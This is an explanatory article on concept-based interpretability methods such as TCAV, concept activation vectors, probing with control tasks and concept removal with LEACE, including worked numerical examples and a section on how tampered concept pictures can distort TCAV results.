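# What TCAV and other concept-based explanation methods show about relations between concepts

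## Concepts, activations and concept vectors

Concept-based explanation methods use ordinary terms, such as "striped", "female" or "angry", to describe what a neural network has learned. The best known is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed it for image classifiers, which give a photograph a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "cab". A person supplies example pictures of a concept, and the method tests whether the score for a class responds to that concept.

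Most concept-based explanation methods deal with one concept at a time, but human concepts are related to each other. Dogs are animals, brown hair resembles black hair, and in a picture of a red cube beside a blue ball, the redness belongs to the cube. It is harder to tell whether a network has learned relations like these than whether its "zebra" score responds to stripes, and a method built for single concepts may not be enough.

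### What a heatmap leaves out

Before TCAV, the usual way to explain an image classifier was a saliency map, a heatmap of the picture. In the simplest version, a program computes how much a slight change to each pixel would change the class score, and colours the pixels with the largest effect most brightly. The map shows which region mattered, but not what in the region mattered. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) gives the example of a golf ball, whose dimples and round shape occupy the same pixels. A bright ball on the map is therefore consistent with a network that relies on either feature or both. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints two maps of one dog photograph that look essentially the same, although one is for the class "Siberian husky" and the other is for "transverse flute".

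Kim and colleagues measured how badly saliency maps can mislead people. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written in each picture, and varied how often the word matched the object. A network could therefore learn to rely on the object, the word, or both. To see which it used, they tested each network on pictures without captions, where high accuracy meant that it had been using the object. They then showed saliency maps to 50 people and asked how important the object and the caption had been. People answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. TCAV scores closely matched how much the networks relied on the object and the caption, though the comparison is not quite even because people had to interpret only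 the maps.

TCAV lets the analyst ask directly about the caption or about stripes. To ask about stripes, the analyst needs something inside the network that corresponds to "striped".

### Activations and concept sets

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another and passes it on. The numbers that a layer produces for one input are its activations. An image layer 14 positions wide and 14 high, with 512 values at each position, produces 100,352 activations. This list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. Each photograph then corresponds to a point, and photographs with similar activations lie close together.

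Activations capture different properties at different depths in a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this observation to early work on image networks, where the first layers detected edges and deeper ones responded to more complex patterns. A single activation seldom represents one recognizable concept, because many activations respond to several unrelated properties. Researchers therefore look for concepts in combinations of activations, which correspond to directions in activation space.

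The analyst defines a concept by example. For "striped", the examples are photographs of striped things, which need not come from the network's training data. Kim and colleagues sometimes used only 30 pictures per concept, taken from an image search engine. Whatever the examples have in common becomes part of the concept, even if the analyst didn't intend it. When Kim and colleagues used a "CEO" vector to rank pictures of stripes, the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because the people in the "CEO" pictures wore suits and ties.

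### Two recipes for a concept vector

A concept vector is any direction in activation space that represents a concept. The original TCAV method obtains one by training a linear classifier. The analyst collects activations at one layer for pictures of the concept and for a second set of pictures, usually random ones. The analyst then searches for a vector *w* and a number *b* such that *w · h + b* is positive when the activation *h* comes from a concept picture and negative otherwise. (The dot product *w · h* multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results.) The points where *w · h + b* is zero form a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in more). The vector *w* is perpendicular to this boundary, points towards the concept's side, and is called the concept activation vector, or CAV. When researchers train the same kind of classifier only to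 test whether some piece of information can be read from a layer, they call it a linear probe.

The other common method, difference of means, needs no classifier. The analyst averages the activations of the concept pictures and subtracts the average activations of the comparison pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, cite a measurement in which this method made the computation about 46 times faster on average.

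A concept vector depends on the comparison set. Subtracting the average activation for negative film reviews from the average for positive ones contrasts a quality with its opposite, while subtracting the average for neutral reviews contrasts it with its absence. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) therefore treats these as two separate vectors. The vector also varies with the random pictures an analyst draws for comparison. Wenkmann and Garreau proved, under mild assumptions, that this variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random pictures, so doubling the number roughly halves the variance.

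A small example with invented numbers illustrates both recipes. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and an analyst has striped and unstriped versions of three photographs.

| Photograph | Without stripes | With stripes | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | (3, 2) | (5, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Shirt | (3, 4) | (5, 4) | (2, 0) |
| Wall | (0, 0) | (8, 6) | (8, 6) |
| Average | (2, 2) | (6, 4) | (4, 2) |

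The difference of means is (6, 4) − (2, 2) = (4, 2). With matched pairs like these, it always equals the average of the individual shifts. By default, the original TCAV software uses a support vector machine, a classifier designed to find the line that separates the two groups with the widest gap on both sides. Here, that is the vertical line where the first activation equals 4, with the three striped versions to its right and the three plain ones to its left. The line's normal vector is (1, 0).

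Researchers mostly compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (1, 0) and (4, 2) it is 4 ÷ √20, or about 0.89, an angle of about 27 degrees, so the two vectors for "striped" computed from the same six points differ somewhat. Cosine similarity can also compare a concept vector with the activations of a single picture, which is how Kim and colleagues ranked the pictures of stripes. Between concept vectors, it is the most common measure of how similarly a network represents two concepts.

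Analysts use a concept vector in two main ways. TCAV moves a picture's activations a tiny step along the vector and checks whether the class score rises. Steering adds a larger multiple of the vector to the activations while the model runs, to change the output.

### Three claims under one name

Researchers often justify these recipes by saying that networks represent concepts "linearly". *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of that word, and much of what a concept vector can show about relations depends on which of them holds.

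The weakest meaning is that a flat boundary separates inputs that have the concept from inputs that lack it. The invented points pass this test. Nearly everything else also passes if the boundary is checked only on the examples used to train the classifier. *Probing the Probes* (2025) tried 148 concepts and separated every one perfectly on its training examples. A boundary was easy to find because the layer had far more dimensions than there were examples. Separation is informative only on pictures not used to train the classifier. Kim and colleagues checked on such pictures and found that colours were easy to separate throughout the network, while objects became easier to separate in the later layers.

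A stronger claim is that changing the concept always moves the activations in the same direction. This is false for the invented points, even though a boundary perfectly separates the striped ones from the unstriped ones. Adding stripes moves the chair and the shirt along (2, 0), but it moves the wall along (8, 6), about 37 degrees away.

Sonthalia and colleagues tested this second claim on 46 vision models and ten changes of concept, such as two to three, clean to dirty and dog to horse. They paired images that differed in the concept but otherwise had activations as close as possible, then checked whether the shift in one pair pointed the same way as the average shift of the others. Within one kind of image, such as handwritten digits, the agreement beat chance in 99.1% of tests. When the direction came from one kind of image and the pairs from another, such as digits and raised fingers,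 the figure fell to 52.2%, ranging from 99.3% for dog to horse down to 18.3% for dry to wet. A vector for "three" fitted to digits may therefore have little to do with three fingers. Models trained to match pictures with captions did better on this test than ordinary classifiers. Agreement can also beat chance and still be weak. In one standard image classifier, the average cosine similarity for two to three among handwritten digits was 0.45, an angle of more than 60 degrees, although some of that spread must come from imperfect pairing.

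Much of the appeal of a constant direction comes from word vectors. In early language models, the vector for "king" minus that for "queen" came close to "man" minus "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that this pattern was uneven, with one well-known set of word vectors solving 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one. Some concepts do not form a line. Later work found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside two language models, so the step from Monday to Tuesday cannot point the same way as the step from Thursday to Friday.

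The third claim, additivity, is that the vector for a compound such as "red house" should be the sum of a part for "red", a part for "house" and a constant. Suppose a blue bike is at (1, 3), a red bike at (4, 3) and a blue house at (1, 7). Going from blue to red adds (3, 0) for the bike, so the red house should be at (4, 7). If it is at (6, 7) instead, the shift from blue to red has the same direction for houses as for bikes, but it is longer, so additivity fails. Additivity is therefore a stronger claim than constant direction, because the length of the shift has to match too.

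Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, found that sums of this kind often approximate the vectors for compound phrases in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their example includes a difficult case, "green house", which has a meaning that can't be inferred from "green car". They also proved that in a model of CLIP's type, exact additivity holds only if the model treats the parts as independent of each other once the image is given. Assuming that concept vectors add up therefore means assuming something about how the concepts relate. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, found only partial additivity in CLIP and two other families of vision models.

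Training a classifier to get a CAV requires only the first claim, but interpreting it as the direction of "more striped" for every picture requires the second.

### Learned dictionaries and built-in concepts

Unlike both of these methods, a sparse autoencoder does not need a person to name the concept first. It is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of directions from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary from unlabelled data, under a penalty that keeps most entries at zero for any one input. The entries are called features, and people or other models interpret them afterwards. A well-known feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The dictionary usually has more entries than the layer has dimensions because of superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines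 as a network representing more features than it has dimensions, so that the directions have to overlap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone cannot reliably distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.

A concept bottleneck model is built to predict a list of named concepts, such as "striped" and "has hooves", and then compute its answer from those predictions alone. A person can correct a wrong concept prediction and see how the answer changes. The usual version needs a label for every concept on every training image, which is expensive. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that these models can also leak, meaning that the concept predictions carry extra information about the image and the stage that computes the answer comes to rely on that information instead of on the concepts.

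### How two concepts can be related

Two concepts can be related in several ways at once. "Dog" and "animal" are similar, they occur together, and one includes the other. Some relations, such as inclusion, have a direction, since every dog is an animal but not every animal is a dog. Similarity is symmetric, so brown hair is as similar to black hair as black hair is to brown.

| Relation | What it means | Everyday example |
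|---|---|---|
| Joint effect on an output | Two concepts together change the answer in a way that their separate effects do not add up to | Stripes and a horse's shape together suggest a zebra; neither does alone |
| Correlation | Two concepts tend to occur together | Cars and highways in photographs |
| Similarity | Two concepts have much in common | Brown hair and black hair |
| Inclusion | Every instance of one concept is an instance of the other | Every dog is an animal |
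| Binding to the same object | Two properties belong to one thing and not to its neighbour | A red cube beside a blue ball, as opposed to a blue cube beside a red ball |
| Causal dependence | Changing one concept changes the other, though not necessarily the reverse | Rain makes the street wet; hosing down the street does not bring rain |

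## How TCAV measures sensitivity to a concept

An analyst can compute a concept vector for "striped" in any network, even one whose "zebra" score does not depend on stripes. TCAV therefore also tests whether the "zebra" score rises when the activations move along the vector.

### From a vector to a score

Kim and colleagues start by training a CAV, *v*, at one layer and scaling it to a length of 1. They then take pictures of the class, such as photographs of zebras, and compute a gradient for each one. The gradient is a list of rates, one per activation: how fast the "zebra" score changes as that activation rises and the others stay fixed. (The class score here is the logit, the raw number a network computes for a class before converting the numbers for all classes into probabilities.) The dot product of the gradient and the concept vector is the picture's conceptual sensitivity:

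*S = gradient · v*

*S* is the slope of the class score in the direction of the concept. If *S* is 0.5, a step of length 0.01 along *v* raises the "zebra" score by about 0.005.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures with *S* above zero. Suppose a layer has two activations, the vector for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), and the analyst has four pictures of zebras.

| Photograph | Gradient | Calculation | Sensitivity |
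|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 | 0.6 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | (1, −1) | 0.6 − 0.8 | −0.2 |
| D | (−0.5, 1) | −0.3 + 0.8 | 0.5 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. A score near 1 means that moving towards the concept raises the class score for almost every picture, while a score near 0 usually means that it lowers the class score for almost all of them. Pictures with a sensitivity of exactly zero also reduce the TCAV score, because only positive sensitivities count towards it.

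Counting signs makes the result independent of the vector's length and the scale of the class score, but it also discards the size of the effect. Four sensitivities of 0.001 would give a TCAV score of 1, higher than the 0.75 in the table. Some software therefore also reports a magnitude, which is the average of the sensitivities. In *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the software library Captum, the "striped" concept gets a TCAV score of 1.00 for zebras at one layer with either of two random comparison sets, but the magnitude is 2.20 with one set and 1.08 with the other.

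A positive sensitivity means more of the concept would raise the class score. It does not mean the concept is in the picture or that it produced the classification. The sensitivity is also a slope at a single point, so it may not predict how the class score responds to a larger change. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) avoids this problem by moving the activations a measurable distance along the concept vector and recording how the prediction changes.

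### Testing against chance

Any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even if both sets are random. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues train the CAV repeatedly, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value expected from a random direction. The test is two-sided, so a concept can pass by either raising or lowering the class score. They also halve the usual significance threshold (a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses).

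The test does remove some false results. At one layer of an image classifier, "dotted" had a high TCAV score for zebras, and the test rejected it. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important texture.

Captum uses a slightly different test, which compares the scores for "striped" with the scores for random sets of pictures treated as if they were concepts. This lets the analyst measure the chance level instead of assuming it is 0.5.

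Passing either test doesn't show much. With 500 runs, even a small deviation from 0.5 is statistically significant. For example, if the scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 would easily pass. The concept pictures also stay the same in every run, so the original test can detect a result caused by an unusual set of random pictures, but not one caused by a flaw in the concept pictures. The "CEO" vector that picked out pinstripes could get consistent scores across all 500 runs and pass.

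### The original experiments

Kim and colleagues first applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used image classifiers. They tested colours, textures, objects, gender and race, none of which the networks had been trained to name. Many results fit common sense, such as red being important for "fire engine", stripes for "zebra" and Siberian huskies for "dogsled". Others suggested bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", and the "ping-pong ball" score was sensitive to race. For "dumbbell", the concept "arms" was more important than the alternatives. This matched an earlier finding that a computer-generated picture of what the network associated with dumbbells included an arm holding one. Textures had their effect in earlier layers, and race in layers closer to the output.

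Agreement with common sense is fairly weak evidence. Nobody had independently measured how much these networks relied on stripes or arms, and concepts could produce some of the same scores just by occurring together in photographs.

The experiment with captioned pictures, in which people did badly with saliency maps, is a better check. Kim and colleagues trained four networks, each on pictures with a different rate of wrong captions. They made a caption wrong by replacing it with a random word such as "rabbit". To define the caption concept, they kept the captions and shuffled all the other pixels.

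For cabs, accuracy on pictures without captions showed that all four networks relied more on the object than on the caption, and the TCAV scores agreed. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the object. This is the best evidence in the original paper, because accuracy without captions is a measure of what a network relies on that doesn't depend on TCAV. The test is also an easy case, because there are only three classes and the caption and the object mostly occupy different parts of the picture.

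The study of saliency maps tested two kinds of map on only two of the four networks, one trained with captions that were always right and one with captions that were always random. In more than half of the conditions, people either saw no significant difference in importance between the object and the caption or rated the wrong one as more important. Whenever one kind of map led them to the right answer, the other did not, so a user who didn't already know the answer would not have known which map to trust.

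The medical test used a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe), and doctors assign them by looking for particular signs. For grade 4, the signs that doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, the model was sensitive to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2. The model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell it to give these aneurysms less weight. The sensitivity to aneurysms plausibly explains the errors, but this explanation relies on one expert's judgment, and Kim and colleagues did not reduce the sensitivity to see whether the errors went away.

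In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues altered an image of random noise and a photograph without a zebra until the network classified both as zebras with at least 99% confidence. The TCAV scores for such images were distributed differently from those for real zebra pictures. The researchers suggest that unusual scores might one day be used to detect manipulated images, though they did not build a detector.

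### Relative concept vectors

The original method compares concepts with each other only through relative CAVs. Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that are far from perpendicular. To tell them apart, Kim and colleagues train a classifier on brown hair against black hair, instead of on each against random pictures. The resulting relative CAV points from one concept towards the other. With three textures, they train stripes against a mixture of dots and mesh, and do the same for the other two. Many of their results for the image classifiers come from relative CAVs, so the high score of "striped" for zebras depends partly on which textures they compared it with.

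It is easiest to see what a relative vector measures with difference of means. The average for brown hair minus the average for black hair equals the ordinary vector for brown hair minus the ordinary vector for black hair, provided that both use the same random pictures, because the random average cancels out. The relative sensitivity is therefore the difference between the two separate sensitivities (before any scaling of the vectors):

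*S(brown against black) = S(brown) − S(black)*

The relative TCAV score is then the share of pictures for which the sensitivity to brown hair is higher than the sensitivity to black hair, though with a trained classifier this holds only approximately. If the sensitivities are 0.6 for brown and 0.5 for black, the relative sensitivity is 0.1. If they are −0.1 and −0.2, it is again 0.1, although both kinds of hair lower the class score. A relative score of 1 can therefore mean that both concepts raise the class score, that both lower it, or that brown hair raises it and black hair lowers it.

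Captum's tutorial compares "striped" with "zigzagged" and "dotted" in this way. "Striped" has by far the highest score for zebras, and the tutorial concludes that stripes are essential to the prediction. But this comparison only supports a ranking of the three textures. The tutorial's separate comparison with random pictures is better evidence that stripes matter, though it doesn't show that they are essential either.

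Relative vectors also show little about how the two concepts are related. Brown hair and black hair have a lot in common, and the subtraction removes what they share. Reversing the order of the concepts only reverses the sign of every sensitivity, so a relative vector cannot show that one concept includes the other. It also does not test how the two concepts act together. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) builds only relative vectors, from pairs of distinct concepts, and describes them as representing the relationship between the concepts. This is true only in the sense that each vector gives the direction from one concept to the other.

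### A stable vector with an unstable score

TCAV scores depend on which random pictures the analyst samples. Wenkmann and Garreau give the example of a score that is 0.7 in one run, which indicates a positive effect, and 0.5 in the next, which indicates none. They prove that the variance of a CAV falls roughly as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random pictures. The variance of any single picture's sensitivity falls at the same rate, because the sensitivity is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries, but the variance of the TCAV score doesn't necessarily do so.

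In the example of the four zebras, if a new draw of random pictures turns the vector from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), an angle of about 16 degrees, the sensitivities become 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Their average hardly changes, from 0.425 to 0.45, but the TCAV score rises from 0.75 to 1 because the sensitivity for photograph C changes sign, from −0.2 to 0.2.

More data makes the sign of the estimated sensitivity much more reliable for some pictures but doesn't help for others. Suppose the estimate is normally distributed around the true sensitivity *μ* with variance *σ²/N*, where *N* is the number of examples. The probability that the estimate is positive is then Φ(√*N* · *μ/σ*), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If *μ* is a tenth of *σ*, this probability is 84% with 100 examples and 98% with 400. If *μ* is exactly zero, it is 50% however many examples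 the analyst collects. Averaging over a class does not remove the problem, because the sensitivities of all its pictures depend on the same vector, so several borderline pictures can change sign together.

Wenkmann and Garreau tested this on photographs, income records and film reviews, and on models that combine images with text, using *N* random examples, with *N* between 10 and 300. The variance of the vectors fell about as 1/*N* in every setting, but the variance of the TCAV scores stayed roughly constant in most. As *N* grows without limit, the variance of the scores can avoid shrinking to zero only if some inputs have a true sensitivity of exactly zero. With 300 examples or fewer, inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero have much the same effect.

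Their remedy is to average the TCAV scores from several independent runs, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. An analyst with 2,000 random pictures would split them into several sets, compute a vector from each, and average the scores. For steering, which uses the vector itself, they recommend using all the pictures to compute a single vector by difference of means.

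Wenkmann and Garreau's theorem treats the concept pictures as fixed, so it leaves out the variation that comes from choosing them. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out the variance of a difference-of-means vector when both sets vary. It is the variance of the random activations divided by the number of random pictures, plus the variance of the concept activations divided by the number of concept pictures. If the two sets are equally spread out and the analyst starts with 30 pictures of each, an unlimited supply of random pictures only halves the total variance, because the other half comes from having just 30 concept pictures.

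### Replacing the count with a smooth score

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) removes the jump at zero. Ordinary TCAV assigns each picture a 1 if *S* is positive and a 0 otherwise. *α-TCAV* instead assigns Φ(*αS*), which is 0.5 when *S* is zero and approaches 1 as *S* rises and 0 as it falls. The class score is the average of these values. The number *α* sets how steep the change is. A very large *α* restores the original count, while an *α* near zero gives every picture about 0.5.

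They recommend two values of *α*, for different purposes. One is the inverse of the standard error of *S*, which is how much the estimated sensitivity typically varies between draws of examples. In the bell-curve model above, this value of *α* is √*N*/*σ*. If the analyst has no prior expectation about the true sensitivity, Φ(*αS*) is then the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. This probability is 0.98 for a picture whose estimated sensitivity is two standard errors above zero, and 0.31 for a picture whose estimated sensitivity is half a standard error below zero. They calculate the standard error separately for each picture because it differs between pictures.

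The other setting gives, on average, the same score as splitting the examples into *s* batches and averaging their TCAV scores, but it needs only one vector. It divides the first value of *α* by √(*s* − 1), which makes the curve flatter. When the true sensitivity is zero, the variance is about a third lower than with splitting. Schnoor and colleagues proved that in their model it is never higher than with splitting.

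The table applies both settings to the four zebras, before and after the vector turns by 16 degrees. For simplicity, every picture has an assumed standard error of 0.4, and *s* is 5.

| Scoring method | Vector (0.6, 0.8) | Vector (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Original count of signs | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Smooth score, probability setting | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Smooth score, matched to five batches | 0.69 | 0.70 |

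Schnoor and colleagues also dispute the advice to split the examples into batches. Each batch produces a noisier vector, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. In the earlier case, where *μ* is a tenth of *σ*, a single vector from 400 examples gives a positive sign 98% of the time, but vectors from five batches of 80 do so only 81% of the time. Wenkmann and Garreau are right that splitting steadies the original score. The smooth score makes splitting unnecessary but requires estimating the standard errors. The smooth score's probability setting is less steady than the average over batches, though steadier than the original count.

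Schnoor and colleagues ran the experiments on photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten species and 40 to 400 examples per vector. They redrew the examples 250 times for each combination. The original count varied most between draws, and the smooth score matched to five batches varied least. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so an analyst who only wants to know which of several clearly different concepts matters most would gain little from the new score.

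To judge accuracy, they compared the scores with the signs given by a reference vector computed from a large set of examples. The results were less clear here because there were two reasonable ways to build the reference. The pooled reference compared all birds that had an attribute with all birds that didn't. It may partly capture species, since some species have the attribute much more often than others. The balanced reference made the same comparison within each species and then averaged the results. The probability setting did particularly well against the pooled reference, while the flatter setting was more robust against the balanced one. Against the balanced reference, some of the smooth scores became slightly less accurate as the number of examples grew, because the vectors were settling on the pooled direction. Smoothing makes a score depend less on which examples were sampled, but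 it doesn't correct a vector that has settled on the wrong direction.

### Tampering with the concept pictures

*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2021) shows that such errors can also be produced on purpose. Brown and Kvinge left the network and the zebra photographs alone and changed only the pictures that define the concept. An optimization program altered each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels, which is hard to see. In one version, it moved each picture's activations towards the average activations of unrelated pictures, so that the concept would seem unimportant. In another, it moved them towards the average for a different concept, so that an irrelevant concept would seem important.

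They measured the effect with magnitudes, using 40 pictures of stripes and 70 sets of random pictures. At one layer of GoogLeNet, the magnitude of "striped" for zebras fell from 0.69 to 0.29, and at the next it fell from 0.90 to 0.39. The second version of the attack made corgis, dumbbells and bubbly textures look more important for the class "honeycomb". The attack's success varied by class and layer. For green snakes, for example, the importance of "scaly" barely fell at one layer and fell much further at another.

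The attacker does not need access to the network under study. Images altered to mislead an analysis of GoogLeNet also lowered the scores for stripes in two networks of different designs, at every layer Brown and Kvinge tested except one. Random noise had a smaller effect, reducing the magnitude from 0.90 to 0.62 at the most affected layer and changing it by less than 0.1 at the three others they list.

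Retraining with new random pictures does not protect against corrupted concept pictures, because all 70 runs use them and produce the same wrong answer. Researchers also tend to reuse collections of concept pictures, and Brown and Kvinge point out that one altered collection could distort many later analyses.

An attacker could also target the comparison pictures, which don't show the concept. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues argue that the choice of these pictures is largely arbitrary and can strongly affect the vector. They show that an attacker who can manipulate the vector can make the sensitivities of chosen classes more positive or more negative, which can raise or lower their TCAV scores. Their attack works on activations instead of real pictures, and they present it as a worst case.

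## What a probe shows: information present and information used

TCAV tests how a model's output responds to a concept, while researchers usually judge a linear probe by its accuracy alone. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs in a language model's activations, those activations contain information about the difference, but the model may not use that information.

### Four claims about a concept

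The statement that a model "represents" a concept can mean any of four things, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A classifier can predict the concept from the activations | Probe accuracy on new examples |
| Usable | The information is in a form that the model's later layers could read | Accuracy of a simple probe, compared with a control |
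| Sensitive | The output changes when the activations move along the concept vector | TCAV for tiny steps, steering for larger ones |
| Relied on | The model's normal output depends on the information | Removal of the concept |

The claim that some classifier can decode a concept from a layer's activations is weak. A powerful enough classifier can identify a dog's breed from the raw pixels of a photograph, but the classifier does most of the computation. Decoding the concept with a linear probe is stronger evidence, because the probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations. A network's layers mostly begin by taking weighted sums of their inputs too, so a linear probe is a reasonable stand-in for what a later layer could extract.

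A model's output can also be sensitive to a direction that the model does not rely on in practice. Even if ordinary inputs hardly vary along a direction, pushing activations along it may change the output. Removing a concept tests reliance more directly, but this test can miss a concept that the model can recover from other information, such as the neighbouring words.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) objected in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a probe may itself learn the task. Activations usually reveal which word the model is reading, so a probe could memorize that "dog" is a noun and "sing" is a verb, and score well even if the activations contain no information about grammar.

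To measure this, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 parts of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe got 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on randomly assigned ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on the first layer benefits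 more from word identity, which is easier to extract from that layer.

Selectivity also has a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe got 74.5% on the control task, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Using random labels does not guarantee that the activations lack the information needed to predict them. If the activations identify the word, they already contain everything the control task requires.

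Researchers still use control tasks, adapting them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would restore its performance when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control on AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The average margin was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

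### Removing a concept

Even a highly selective probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for use by removing information from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used, and trained another probe on what was left, repeating this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

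Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
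| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase fairly well, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Removing parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses them. The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret, because deleting 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations is nearly as destructive. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six is too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

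These results come from BERT's final activations, with the word to be predicted visible in the input. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random removal did. The conclusion that BERT does not use phrase boundaries would therefore be too broad.

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) introduced a more precise way to remove a concept. It proved that a linear classifier can achieve no lower loss than one that ignores the activations, under the usual training losses, exactly when every category has the same average activations. For a concept with two values, deleting one direction, the difference between the two averages, is enough.

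The invented pictures from the first section show why deleting a classifier's direction may not remove all the information about a concept. Deleting the support vector machine's vector for "striped", (1, 0), leaves only the second activation, which still averages 4 for the striped pictures and 2 for the plain ones. Deleting the difference of means, (4, 2), leaves one number per picture, proportional to twice the second activation minus the first, which averages 2 in both groups. LEACE also uses the correlations between activations to change them as little as possible.

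Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 categories. The older procedure removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and left some of the information, while LEACE removed all of it by removing 17 dimensions. The older procedure did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, although probes read parts of speech best from earlier layers. The layer where a concept is easiest to read may therefore not be the one where it matters most.

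They also used LEACE to remove part-of-speech information from every layer of seven larger language models, so that later layers could not recover it. In one of them, LLaMA 7B, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. This is strong evidence that the model relies on something that LEACE removed, but the size of the effect depends on the removal method, since a less precise one raised the error to 3.24.

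### Removing one concept can remove another

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that a removal test can indicate that a model relies on a concept when it does not. Their main theoretical result is that a probe may use features of a correlated concept even when the intended concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy.

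Suppose a layer has two activations, the first for an author's gender and the second for their profession. Two women are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two men are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first activation alone separates the women from the men, but a support vector machine uses the direction (1, 1), which weights both activations equally, because this puts the nearest points about 1.41 from the boundary instead of 1. Deleting that direction moves the women to (0, 0) and (2, −2), and the men to (0, 0) and (−2, 2). Before the deletion, a classifier that used only the sign of the second activation, and not gender, predicted all four professions correctly. Afterwards, it can't predict the professions of the two people at (0, 0).

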